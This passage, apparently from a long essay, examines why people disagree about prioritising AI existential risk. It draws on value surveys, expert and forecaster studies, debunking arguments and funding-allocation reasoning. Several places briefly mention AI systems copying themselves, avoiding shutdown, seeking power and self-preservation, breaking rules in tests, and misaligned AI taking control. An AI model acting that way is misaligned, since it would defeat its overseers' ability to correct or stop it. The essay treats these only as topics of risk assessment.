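| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
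| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the original version, people devoted to reducing existential risk seem to have very different values from everyone else, as they are 62 percentage points above the British public. When both groups read that the future will be very good, the gap falls to 18 points. Reading one paragraph is unlikely to have changed the British participants' moral values. More probably, many had been thinking about the victims rather than what might come afterwards, or had assumed that the future would be nothing special.

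This interpretation is uncertain because a reminder can hint at the answer the researchers want. The good-future version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so it changed more than the forecast. Only 65 of the people devoted to reducing existential risk answered the final question, and many had probably seen Parfit's example before. The remaining 18 points could still reflect a real difference in values.

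In a survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues also compared how well a forecast and a value judgement predicted how bad people thought extinction would be. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51. The correlation was only 0.22 for agreeing that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, which is close to the premise of the total view. These correlations mean that the forecast accounts for about 26% of the variation in judgements of extinction, and the value judgement for about 5%. Optimists also judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.32, so temperament may explain some of the forecast's apparent effect.

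### Whether changing people's reasoning changes their priorities

A person who thinks extinction would be terrible may still not want to spend much on preventing it. In the American sample of 185, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But Coleman and colleagues also asked another 251 Americans to rank reducing this risk among eight issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Much of the agreement in the first survey probably expressed concern about extinction rather than a willingness to put it first, since agreeing required no sacrifice.

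The median American in the first survey thought extinction would have to be 30% likely this century to deserve the highest priority, six times the median estimate of how likely it is. Coleman and colleagues therefore tried to lower this threshold in an experiment with 1,000 people. Half first said how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve the highest priority. This made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%.

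The question about the city hardly changed people's priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer current issues) to +3 (strongly prefer preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 without the question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a further experiment with 568 people, half spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Most learned the method and passed a practice test, but their average priority score was −0.69, compared with −0.68 for the people without training.

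Longtermists calculate priorities from probabilities and losses, but these participants seem to have formed theirs in some other way. They may give much more weight to suffering that exists now, which would be a value judgement. Coleman and colleagues say they didn't examine such preferences rigorously. The participants may also have thought that society can do more about poverty than about extinction. A short lesson doesn't test either explanation well.

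### Where arguments about AI risk diverge

People who argue about AI in public rarely say that extinction would be acceptable. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where their arguments diverge. They used language models to analyse transcripts of 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each guest's statements about AI's risks into chains of reasoning, each made up of a conclusion and the premises that lead to it, including unstated ones. The models also labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Two reviewers checked 200 chains from an extraction in June 2026 and accepted 196 without reservation.

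The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in about 7,500 of them. The researchers used the models to look for "root" disagreements in these contradictory pairs, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

Claims about causes made up 40% of the roots of the speakers' disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and value judgements 11%. Value judgements were 17% of the premises, so the speakers disagreed about them less often than that share would suggest. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI can be kept safe. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep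 up, while Yampolskiy thinks a self-modifying system can't be controlled forever and that one fatal failure would leave no second chance.

The method can evidently detect conflicts over values. When Koçak and colleagues applied it to arguments about AI companions, value judgements made up 33% of disagreements, compared with 26% of premises, though too few guests discussed companions for the excess to be statistically significant. One guest, for example, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness, and another replied that comfort from a machine isn't the good that people want from a friend.

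Koçak and colleagues write that theories which explain disagreement by cultural outlook would not predict their results, but this is doubtful for Kahan's theory. He claims that values influence what people believe about causes and consequences, so people divided by their values would still appear to be arguing about facts. Koçak and colleagues' results show that speakers' stated arguments about AI differ mostly over what will happen. The results don't establish what led each speaker to those beliefs, and the researchers say they make no claims about why the speakers argue as they do.

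Guests on a podcast are arguing about whether AI is dangerous, which is a different question from whether work on AI risk deserves more money than work on pandemics or malaria. How much someone values future lives could decide the second question without coming up in a debate about the first.

### Two pictures of what AI is

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Field asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew certain concepts from machine learning and AI safety. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw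 AI as an uncontrollable agent that will come to want power and self-preservation.

These are beliefs about what AI will be like, so people disagree mainly about what they expect to happen and how they picture the technology in general. The statement closest to a value judgement, that some AIs may have a welfare we should care about, correlated only weakly with the other beliefs. Field says that support for it was similar across professions, but on his five-point scale safety researchers averaged 4.3 and academics 3.3. That gap could reflect a real difference in values, or it could be chance, since the sample included perhaps ten safety researchers.

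Field suggests that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation and resources. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

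But people who already fear AI have more reason to learn these terms, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. In a small experiment within the survey, participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about future technology, and their beliefs barely changed. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because five minutes of reading can't replace years of study.

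### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes a more demanding attempt to find the source of the disagreement. In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

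At the start of the study, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, still a ratio of more than 160 to one. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming, and both gave it about a 90% chance by 2100. They gave fairly similar odds, 40% and 30%, that AI will do severe harm in the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being. They differed mainly about speed. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

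The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. More of the disagreement seemed to come from general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

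A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that this last difference reflected people's outlooks. Anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while people who expect things to continue can cite the past as evidence. If that explains the difference, the worried participants might be as suspicious of long arguments as anyone else when the subject isn't AI.

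Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent evidence that the dispute is not moral. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because none of the institute's four hypotheses was about moral values. The groups shared their information and arguments and still gave very different odds. Differing values could explain the gap, but so could professional habits or experience of which kinds of argument tend to fail.

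More than three years ago, the project's sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would do more than theory to change their minds. Some have occurred since, including the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026. It would be useful to know how much the same people have changed their estimates.

### What a correlation can show

Suppose a large survey found that people who value the long-run future highly also give high odds of an AI catastrophe. Their values might have shaped their beliefs, perhaps by influencing which experts they trust, as in Kahan's experiment.

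People's beliefs about risk might also have shaped their values. A programmer who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone may read about the ethics of extinction and decide that losing the future would be the worst part. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, 86% of people devoted to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad. They may have held that view before they chose the cause, or acquired it from colleagues afterwards. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the judgement may be a key motive for such work, but a single survey can't show which came first.

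Temperament or profession could shape both people's values and the risks they worry about. The institute noticed that its sceptics met deadlines more reliably and spent longer on each question, and early reviewers of its report guessed that the worried group might be more open to new experience. Superforecasters succeed by looking at how often things have happened before, which makes them slow to predict anything unprecedented. A safety researcher's job is to imagine how systems could fail. Either could reach an unusual estimate without holding unusual moral values.

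In Field's survey, most people who wanted to build human-level AI soon thought we could switch it off, while most people who never wanted to build it thought we couldn't. Wishful thinking could explain this pattern, but so could people sensibly judging whether we could switch the AI off before deciding whether to build it.

Researchers could learn more by asking separately how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. They could also ask the same people about dictatorship, population decline and value drift, to distinguish those who fear AI in particular from those who worry about all such risks. And they could survey students before they choose careers, give them all the same material about AI, and survey them again some years later. If the students who valued the long-run future most at the start gave higher odds of catastrophe after reading the material, values would be a more likely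 cause, though researchers would still have to account for temperament.

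## When the source of a concern counts against it

Suppose researchers ran such a survey and found that people's values do cause them to fear AI. A critic could then argue in three steps:

1. This person fears AI because of her values, or because of the company she keeps.
2. Those causes would have led her to fear it whether or not it is dangerous.
3. Her fear is therefore unjustified.

This is a debunking argument, which is meant to show that a belief lacks support because of what caused someone to hold it. Its conclusion is only that she has no good grounds for her fear, so AI might still be dangerous.

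A critic who concludes from the origin of concerns about AI that AI is safe commits the genetic fallacy, which is to reject a claim merely because of its origin. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) traces the term to the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen, who coined it in 1934. The paper's oldest example comes from Xenophanes, who wrote that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses. He implied that the Greeks believed in human-looking gods only because they were human themselves. He may have been right, but it doesn't follow that the gods don't look human.

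A successful debunking argument removes a reason to believe in a risk without showing that the risk isn't real. Suppose you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and then learn that Anna, who has studied the subject, is worried. If people like Anna are three times as likely to become worried when the danger is real as when it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 14%. If you then discover that everyone in Anna's circle becomes worried whether or not the danger is real, her worry is no longer evidence, so your estimate should go back to 5%, not to zero. If she also gives you an argument, you can check it independently of her social circle.

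### Causes that are also reasons

The cause of a belief can also justify it, in which case it is no reason to doubt the belief. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that its name is Owen. An engineer may likewise fear AI because she has read the logs of a test in which a model broke the rules. To debunk her fear, a critic has to find a cause that has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

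The philosopher Katia Vavova calls such a cause an irrelevant influence. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) starts with the case of G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen came to accept the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true by their meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept this distinction and those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He had chosen Oxford mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, which is not a reason to accept the distinction.

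Everyone's beliefs have some causes like this. If all such causes undermined those beliefs, we could hardly believe anything about politics, religion or the future. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought none of them did. If your evidence is good, he argued, you can count it as luck that your upbringing inclined you to believe what the evidence supports. Vavova replies that someone who discovers a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should surely become less confident of it.

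### Possible error and probable error

Vavova uses an imaginary experiment to look for the difference between harmless and harmful influences. You watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the researchers write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden images that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that all of those people found that reading compelling. The researchers can't tell you which half you were in.

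You could not reasonably reply that pets do help, that you believe they do, and that you were therefore lucky enough to see the ordinary video, because that reply relies on the belief in doubt. The experimenter knows that somebody could have manipulated her too, but she has no particular reason to think so and can carry on as before. In Vavova's view, evidence that a belief is likely to be mistaken is a reason to revise it, but the mere possibility of error is not.

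She puts the chance that you saw the hidden images at about 50%, but it may well be higher because the images convinced everyone who saw them. If only half of the other participants found the data compelling, two-thirds of the convinced participants had seen the images. The same reasoning applies to a circle of friends who all fear AI. How much a member should worry about the circle's influence depends partly on how many outsiders reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

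Vavova's rule is that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken about it. An independent reason can't rely on the belief itself, or on the arguments and evidence for it. A stricter rule would require us to revise whenever we lack independent grounds for thinking ourselves reliable. That rule leads to a general scepticism, because nobody can check all her beliefs without relying on some of them. Vavova reports that White suspects worries like Cohen's depend on the stricter rule. Under Vavova's own rule, a critic who wants someone to revise her fear of AI must give some independent reason to think her upbringing distorted her judgement, rather than expect her to prove that it didn't.

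Cohen probably did have such a reason. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, yet their students reached opposite conclusions, so at least one of the schools was probably misleading its students. Apart from the disputed belief itself, he had no reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova adds that he could have worried less if Harvard's leading philosopher had been very charismatic and Oxford's dull, because students are more likely to follow a charismatic teacher into error.

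A safety researcher is in Cohen's position if she thinks that a few years on a product team would have led her to dismiss the danger, and that product teams are just as good a place to learn about AI. Her view is better supported if she can point to a mistake that the other side made and hers did not. For example, superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have, which is some reason to discount their predictions that advanced AI will arrive late. Anyone can check that record without first deciding whether AI will kill people. But the record is about how fast AI progresses, and it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is.

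### Srinivasan's doubts about debunking

Srinivasan is more pessimistic about debunking arguments. She thinks their best hope is the principle that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is "safe", meaning that the method behind it could not easily have led to a false belief. But it is hard to say what the method was. A critic might say that her feminism came from left-wing teaching, and that she would have believed something else if she had gone to a different school. She would answer that her method is to reflect on women's experiences, including her own, rather than to believe whatever she was taught. She thinks nobody can decide which description of her method is correct without first deciding whether her beliefs are justified, which was the original question.

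The same thing can happen with AI. A critic says a researcher's method is to agree with her friends, while she says it is to study how models behave in tests. In this case, though, we can partly check who is right by seeing what she does when her friends and the tests disagree.

Srinivasan also warns that a debunking argument may defeat itself, because the critic's own standards also depend on accidents of background. She remarks that recent training at Oxford makes a philosopher much more likely to accept the safety principle. If such dependence makes a belief unjustified, belief in the safety principle is unjustified too.

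Someone who keeps a belief after learning of its accidental origin has to think of herself as lucky. Srinivasan sees nothing odd in this in biology. William Paley, who died before Darwin was born, believed that nature showed intelligent design but would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. Srinivasan is much less confident that she could use argument alone to persuade a sincere Catholic theologian that homosexuality is permissible.

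Disputes about the probability of an AI catastrophe at least partly resemble Paley's case, because evidence of what AI systems do keeps arriving. Disputes about whether the world loses anything when a happy person is never born look more like the dispute with the theologian. Debunking is therefore least useful against the value premises in a ranking of risks. Everyone, including the critic, got such premises from their culture, their family or evolution, and no track record shows whose are better.

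### A pacifist and an enthusiast

The source of a concern counts most strongly against it when a person has no evidence apart from what her social circle told her, or when she would have held the belief whatever the evidence.

A pacifist studies a missile-warning system because she hates nuclear weapons. She finds a fault that makes the system count a single radar echo as several missiles. An engineer who wants a larger arsenal repeats her test and gets the same result. Her pacifism explains why she looked, but a debunking argument that uses it to dismiss her finding fails, because the engineer would have found nothing if the fault weren't there.

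She was also right to let her values decide where to look. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million, and she and a general agree that it has a 2% chance of finding a serious fault, which they could then repair. The general values that repair at $20 million, so the inspection is worth $400,000 to him and he would skip it. She values the repair at $1 billion, so the inspection is worth $20 million to her. Both have reasoned correctly from their own values. But once she finds the fault, the general should be as sure of it as she is. They may still disagree about what to do, since he will want to repair the system and she may want to scrap the missiles.

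A researcher's values could still distort the larger picture. If she checks a warning system only for faults that cause false alarms, and never for faults that would make it miss a real attack, every fault on her list may be genuine, but the list will be a poor guide to which kind of failure is more likely. The same could happen in a field where most people study how AI might go wrong. The remedy is to keep the findings and have people with other values search as well.

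Suppose an enthusiast has loved the idea of thinking machines since childhood, and every January he gives a 90% chance that an AI will pass some demanding test by December. None does for four years, and in the fifth January he says 90% again. If his figure had been right each year, the probability of four failures in a row would have been 1 in 10,000. If another forecaster had said 30% every year and been right, it would have been about 24%, so the results favour her figure over his by about 2,400 to one.

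The origin of his forecast does count against it, because he would have made it whatever happened. An AI may pass the test in the fifth year, but his forecast was no reason to expect that. The same problem applies to a pessimist who predicts a catastrophe every year with the same confidence, and to a sceptic who says after each advance that the hard part is still to come.

A forecast can stay the same for good reason. Someone who gives a one-in-a-million annual chance of a large asteroid strike should say the same after a year without one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, neither side's estimate changed much, but the participants mostly exchanged arguments rather than waiting for results. An unchanged forecast is a bad sign when something has happened that the forecaster had said was unlikely.

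### The same argument against those who dismiss the risk

People who dismiss AI risk also have values, employers and loyalties. An engineer who builds AI for a living has a motive to find it safe, just as an employee of a safety institute has a motive to find it dangerous. A professor who has spent decades on a different approach to AI may not want to believe that the current one is powerful. If influences like these make fear of AI unjustified, they also make confidence in its safety unjustified.

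In the example with Anna, debunking her worry returned your estimate to 5%, and debunking a sceptic's calm would do the same. This is easy to miss if we assume that discounting a fear should leave us believing we are safe.

Discounting both sides equally doesn't give a reader an estimate either, so the reader still has to look at their evidence. In the institute's project, the two sides ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of those figures is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, another common way to pool forecasts, gives less than 2%.

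Critics can often accuse the same person of opposite biases. For example, the leader of an Anthropic safety team warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. He might exaggerate the danger because it makes his team more important, or play it down because his employer sells AI. Unless somebody can show which influence is stronger, neither is a reason to adjust his estimate of the risk.

Sometimes the influences are unequal, as with Vavova's charismatic teacher. If people on one side would lose their income by changing their minds, and people on the other would lose nothing, a reader has some reason to trust the second group more. But agreement doesn't rule out a distorting influence. White thinks that irrelevant influences worry us only because they reveal disagreement, but Vavova points out that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, they would all agree and still have reason to worry.

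Some critics care less about whether a belief is justified than about its effects. Srinivasan reads Nietzsche and Foucault as asking whose power a set of ideas supports. One could similarly ask whether talk of AI catastrophe helps the leading companies by making their products seem powerful, and whether reassurance that AI is safe helps them by keeping regulators away. Both could be true whether or not AI is dangerous.

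### Questions to put to a stated priority

A concern's origin rarely settles whether it is sound, so a reader will usually learn more by questioning the priority itself, such as a donor's claim that AI should get her next dollar.

She can check whether AI would still come first if her values were different by trying other value premises, as in the worked ranking of three actions. If AI comes first only on the total view, she may be right to choose it, but she should defend the total view and not present her choice as following from the evidence alone.

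Someone who raises a concern about a distant risk should be able to name, in advance, a result that would lower her estimate of the danger and another that would raise it, and say roughly by how much. If she can't, other people can't use her estimate as evidence, although the danger may be real.

A person can have excellent evidence that AI is dangerous without ever having asked how likely a permanent dictatorship is, or what her money could do about it. She has good reason to worry about AI, but she doesn't yet have a reason to put it first, because she hasn't compared it with other risks.

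## Why AI draws more attention than other issues on the same horizon

AI's fair rivals for a donor's attention are the issues on the same horizon, meaning problems likely to matter in the same period. The main ones are:

- engineered pandemics, which an attack or a laboratory accident could start
- nanotechnology, especially machines that could build weapons atom by atom
- population decline, if birth rates stay low for generations
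- cultural drift in human norms and values
- the concentration of human power through AI, for example under a dictator whose soldiers and officials are machines
- the treatment of digital minds, if some AIs turn out to have welfare
- space governance, the rules for who may claim energy and materials beyond Earth

Two of these competing issues, the concentration of power and the treatment of digital minds, also come from AI, so part of the dispute is about which AI risk should come first. Most of the attention so far has gone to the risk that misaligned AIs will take control from humans.

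### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, usually compare problems by three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve. Neglectedness is how little other people are already doing about it. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of what an extra dollar achieves:

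*good per extra dollar = good from solving the whole problem × share solved by a 1% increase in resources × percentage increase that a dollar buys*

Suppose people spend $100 million a year on one problem and $10 million on another. Solving the first would do five times as much good, and a 1% increase in spending solves the same share of either. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for the first problem and a 10% increase for the second, so it does about twice as much good when spent on the second.

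A donor's values mostly affect her estimate of scale, as in the worked example of three actions. Tractability and neglectedness are mainly questions of fact, though the facts are often hard to find.

The issues that compete with AI for attention do well on different criteria. Engineered pandemics are fairly tractable, because people already know of useful measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment. Population decline is less neglected than it looks from inside the effective altruism movement, since several governments already pay parents to have more children. Cultural drift is very neglected, but it is hard to say what a donor's first $1 million would fund. Neglect can be a warning as well as an opportunity, because people may have left a problem alone after finding they could do nothing about it.

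### Hanson's rule and his case for waiting

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson proposed a simpler way to divide attention, in which futurists list the possible scenarios and give each one effort in proportion to its probability, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". He would keep this extra share small at first, because he thinks nobody can tell how extreme a scenario is until people have explored it in detail.

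By this rule, Hanson thought AI was getting far too much attention. He thought a dozen researchers could be fine, and even a hundred might be justified if their work also advanced subjects such as decision theory. He objected instead to AI's share of "altruistic mind space". He agreed that people working on AI risk were a tiny share of the world's population, but thought they were too large a share of those who think seriously about the future. Tens or hundreds of thousands of people think about the future in their spare time, he said, and very many of them concentrate on AI risk although they can do little about it. Hanson wasn't a disinterested judge, since he wanted more attention for other scenarios, including the one in his own book *The Age of Em*. Other critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention from the harm AI does today.

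Hanson also thought most of the work was premature. People who wait will know more about the problem and can invest their money in the meantime. At 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century.

Hanson used the example of asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war to answer supporters of "field-building", who want to train researchers and found institutions even if advanced AI is far away. A field of nuclear arms control founded in 1000 would have had to last over nine centuries before nuclear weapons existed. Hanson would start building a field only when the time needed to build it roughly matches the time left until people need it.

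Hanson allowed for one case in which it would make sense to prepare now. If AI will arrive in a single sudden breakthrough, and the average wait is two centuries, there might be a 1 in 200 chance of it every year, and nobody could influence the AI afterwards. But if progress consists of many small improvements, people will see the danger coming and can respond to real systems. Hanson thinks innovation has mostly come through small improvements. He points out that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time, and that in every academic field the few most-cited papers account for only a small part of all citations. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he was still puzzled that many researchers rejected the sudden scenario but considered early work on AI risk a priority.

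Shorter timelines have weakened this case for waiting considerably. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, thought that much of Hanson's disagreement with people who worry about AI came from his timeline of a century or more. Most of the forecasts made in 2026 fall between 2027 and 2050. If a research field takes fifteen years to build, then by Hanson's rule its founders should have started already or should start now. Waiting also earns much less over a shorter period, since $1 million invested at 5% a year grows by only about $280,000 in five years. Researchers also now have real systems to study.

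One of Hanson's arguments doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. In 2022 he compared losing control of an AI to a coup in a company or an army. He argued that owners already have ways to prevent coups, that competitors limit the damage any one organisation can do, and that liability insurance can compensate bystanders. If he is right, short timelines only mean that companies will soon have to deal with some new but manageable failures. He also feared that early warnings would make the public stop listening, as he thinks happened with enthusiasts who have said for fifty years that it is time to colonise space. That fear is still reasonable, because if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, some people will trust the next forecast less, even if it is better.

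### How the judgement of stakes decides the shares

Hanson's rule is exactly right if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the effort on a scenario does as much good as the one before. Let *p* be a scenario's probability, *s* its stakes and *x* its share of the total effort. The best division of effort maximizes the sum of *p* × *s* × ln *x* over all scenarios. An extra dollar must then do equal good in every scenario, because otherwise moving money between scenarios would improve the result. The good done by an extra dollar is proportional to *p* × *s*/*x*, so each scenario's share should be proportional to its probability times its stakes.

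The table applies this to four scenarios with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The shares are rounded.

| Probability | Share if stakes are equal | Share if the 10% scenario is 10 times worse | Share if it is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 21% | 4% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |

If the stakes are equal, each scenario's share of the effort matches its probability, as Hanson proposed. If the least likely scenario is ten times worse than the others, its weight rises from 10 to 100 in a total of 190, and it gets about 53% of the effort. The forecasts are the same in every column, so the shares differ only because the judgement of stakes differs.

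The donor's values determine how large this judgement can be. Someone who counts only people now alive can't think a disaster that kills everyone is more than four times as bad as one that kills a quarter of humanity, so she would give the 10% scenario at most 31% of her money. A total utilitarian who expects a vast future might think extinction a million times worse and give it practically everything. Hanson's advice to keep the extra share small therefore suits some donors better than others, namely those who care mainly about the near future or who distrust all estimates of extreme stakes.

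The best way to divide effort also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the good done rises with the square root of effort, each scenario's share should be proportional to (probability × stakes)². If all four scenarios had equal stakes, the 40% scenario would get 53% of the effort and the 10% scenario would get 3%. If the 10% scenario were ten times worse than the others, its share would rise to 78%. Nobody knows which pattern of returns fits research on AI or pandemics.

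These shares apply to everyone's combined effort, not to each person's. If 80% of other donors' money already goes to a scenario that should get 53%, a new donor should fund other scenarios, even if she agrees that this one is the most important. Some apparent disagreement about values may just be people trying to fill different funding gaps.

### How nanotechnology lost its place beside AI

At a July 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, researchers gave their best guesses about what would happen before 2100. The table gives their median answers, as reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

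| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

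The participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19%. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction and were rated much more likely than AI to cause smaller disasters. Several participants also named a totalitarian world government as a risk, though it wasn't on the list.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and warned that participants may have overrated dangers that came easily to mind. People who attend a conference on catastrophes also probably consider them more likely than other people do.

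Participants' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction was half their median estimate that it would kill a million people. For engineered pandemics, the ratio was one-fifteenth. Participants apparently expected a deadly AI to kill either few people or everyone. This helps explain why people who mainly wanted to prevent extinction were drawn to AI as a cause, even when they thought a pandemic was more likely to kill a million people.

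Others in this circle also feared nanotechnology. Bostrom put its misuse at the top of his 2002 ranking, and Bostrom (2009) still listed nanotechnology beside designer viruses and superintelligence. He cited Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, for the claim that it might produce weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs. After about 2010, people worried about extinction discussed nanotechnology much less, and few explained why.

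One explanation is that nanotechnology has progressed slowly. In 2015 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, looked into atomically precise manufacturing, the technique that would make such weapons possible. It found little agreement on whether the technique was feasible or when it might arrive. The experts it spoke to thought that someone watching the field closely would almost certainly notice dangerous progress in advance, unless a government developed the technique in secret. This is a good reason to spend less on nanotechnology for now, and Hanson gave the same kind of reason for waiting on AI. Meanwhile AI was improving quickly, so a person who followed the evidence would have shifted her attention from nanotechnology to AI without changing her values.

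Drexler's revised view of self-replicating machines explains less of the difference in attention between AI and nanotechnology. In the 1980s he warned of "grey goo", tiny machines that consume the living world to make copies of themselves. He later concluded that this couldn't happen by accident, because someone would have to design such machines deliberately, and that other dangers from nanotechnology would come sooner. But he published that view by 2004, four years before the Oxford conference. The participants also thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction, and his revision was no reason to fear weapons less.

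Nanotechnology may also have drawn less attention than AI because few scientists worked on it. Its early supporters wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the chemists whose help they needed. The chemists in turn kept them out of mainstream science. This left few scientists to warn about the technology, but it also left few to build the machines, which reduced the danger. So the lack of a research community can be a sound reason to worry less about a technology, even if a quarrel caused it.

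### The move from extinction to concentrated power

Attention has also shifted from one AI danger to another. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026), the longtermist Michelle Hutchinson asked why people who once concentrated on extinction now worry so much about a small group using AI to seize power. Hutchinson found the change puzzling because extinction is clearly permanent, while most attempts to influence the distant future lose their effect within years or centuries.

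She gives three developments that she thinks justify some of the change:

- Aligning AI looks more promising than many people expected. Current models can usually work out what a person wants from a short, vague request. More people also work on the problem now, so one more may add less.
- AI has improved steadily and fairly fast. Ambitious people therefore have time to see how useful it would be to control it, but governments may not have time to adapt.
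- The US government is in a worse state than she might have expected. It opposes AI safety laws and has less respect for the separation of powers.

Her other explanations could have changed people's minds without giving them a good reason. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made the hunger for power in AI companies more vivid, even to people who had expected it. Political division in the United States made protecting democracy feel more urgent. And longtermists now work with many people who care little about the very distant future and find a seizure of power more plausible than extinction. That gives longtermists an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasise the seizure of power.

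Reasons and mere causes are harder to separate than this list suggests. Division in the United States is a source of anxiety, but it may also be evidence about the risk, because it could make a seizure of power easier. Whether it justifies a change in priorities depends on how much more likely it makes one, not on how alarming it feels. Hutchinson is unsure how much weight her reasons deserve. She now gives risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, but worries that she is partly deferring to the mood around her.

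MacAskill replied that some of the change corrects an imbalance. He estimates that effective altruists and the AI safety community put ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would do more good preventing concentrated power, unless the probability, stakes and tractability of misaligned AI together give it at least that many times the weight. A person can therefore switch to that work while still believing that misaligned AI is the greater danger.

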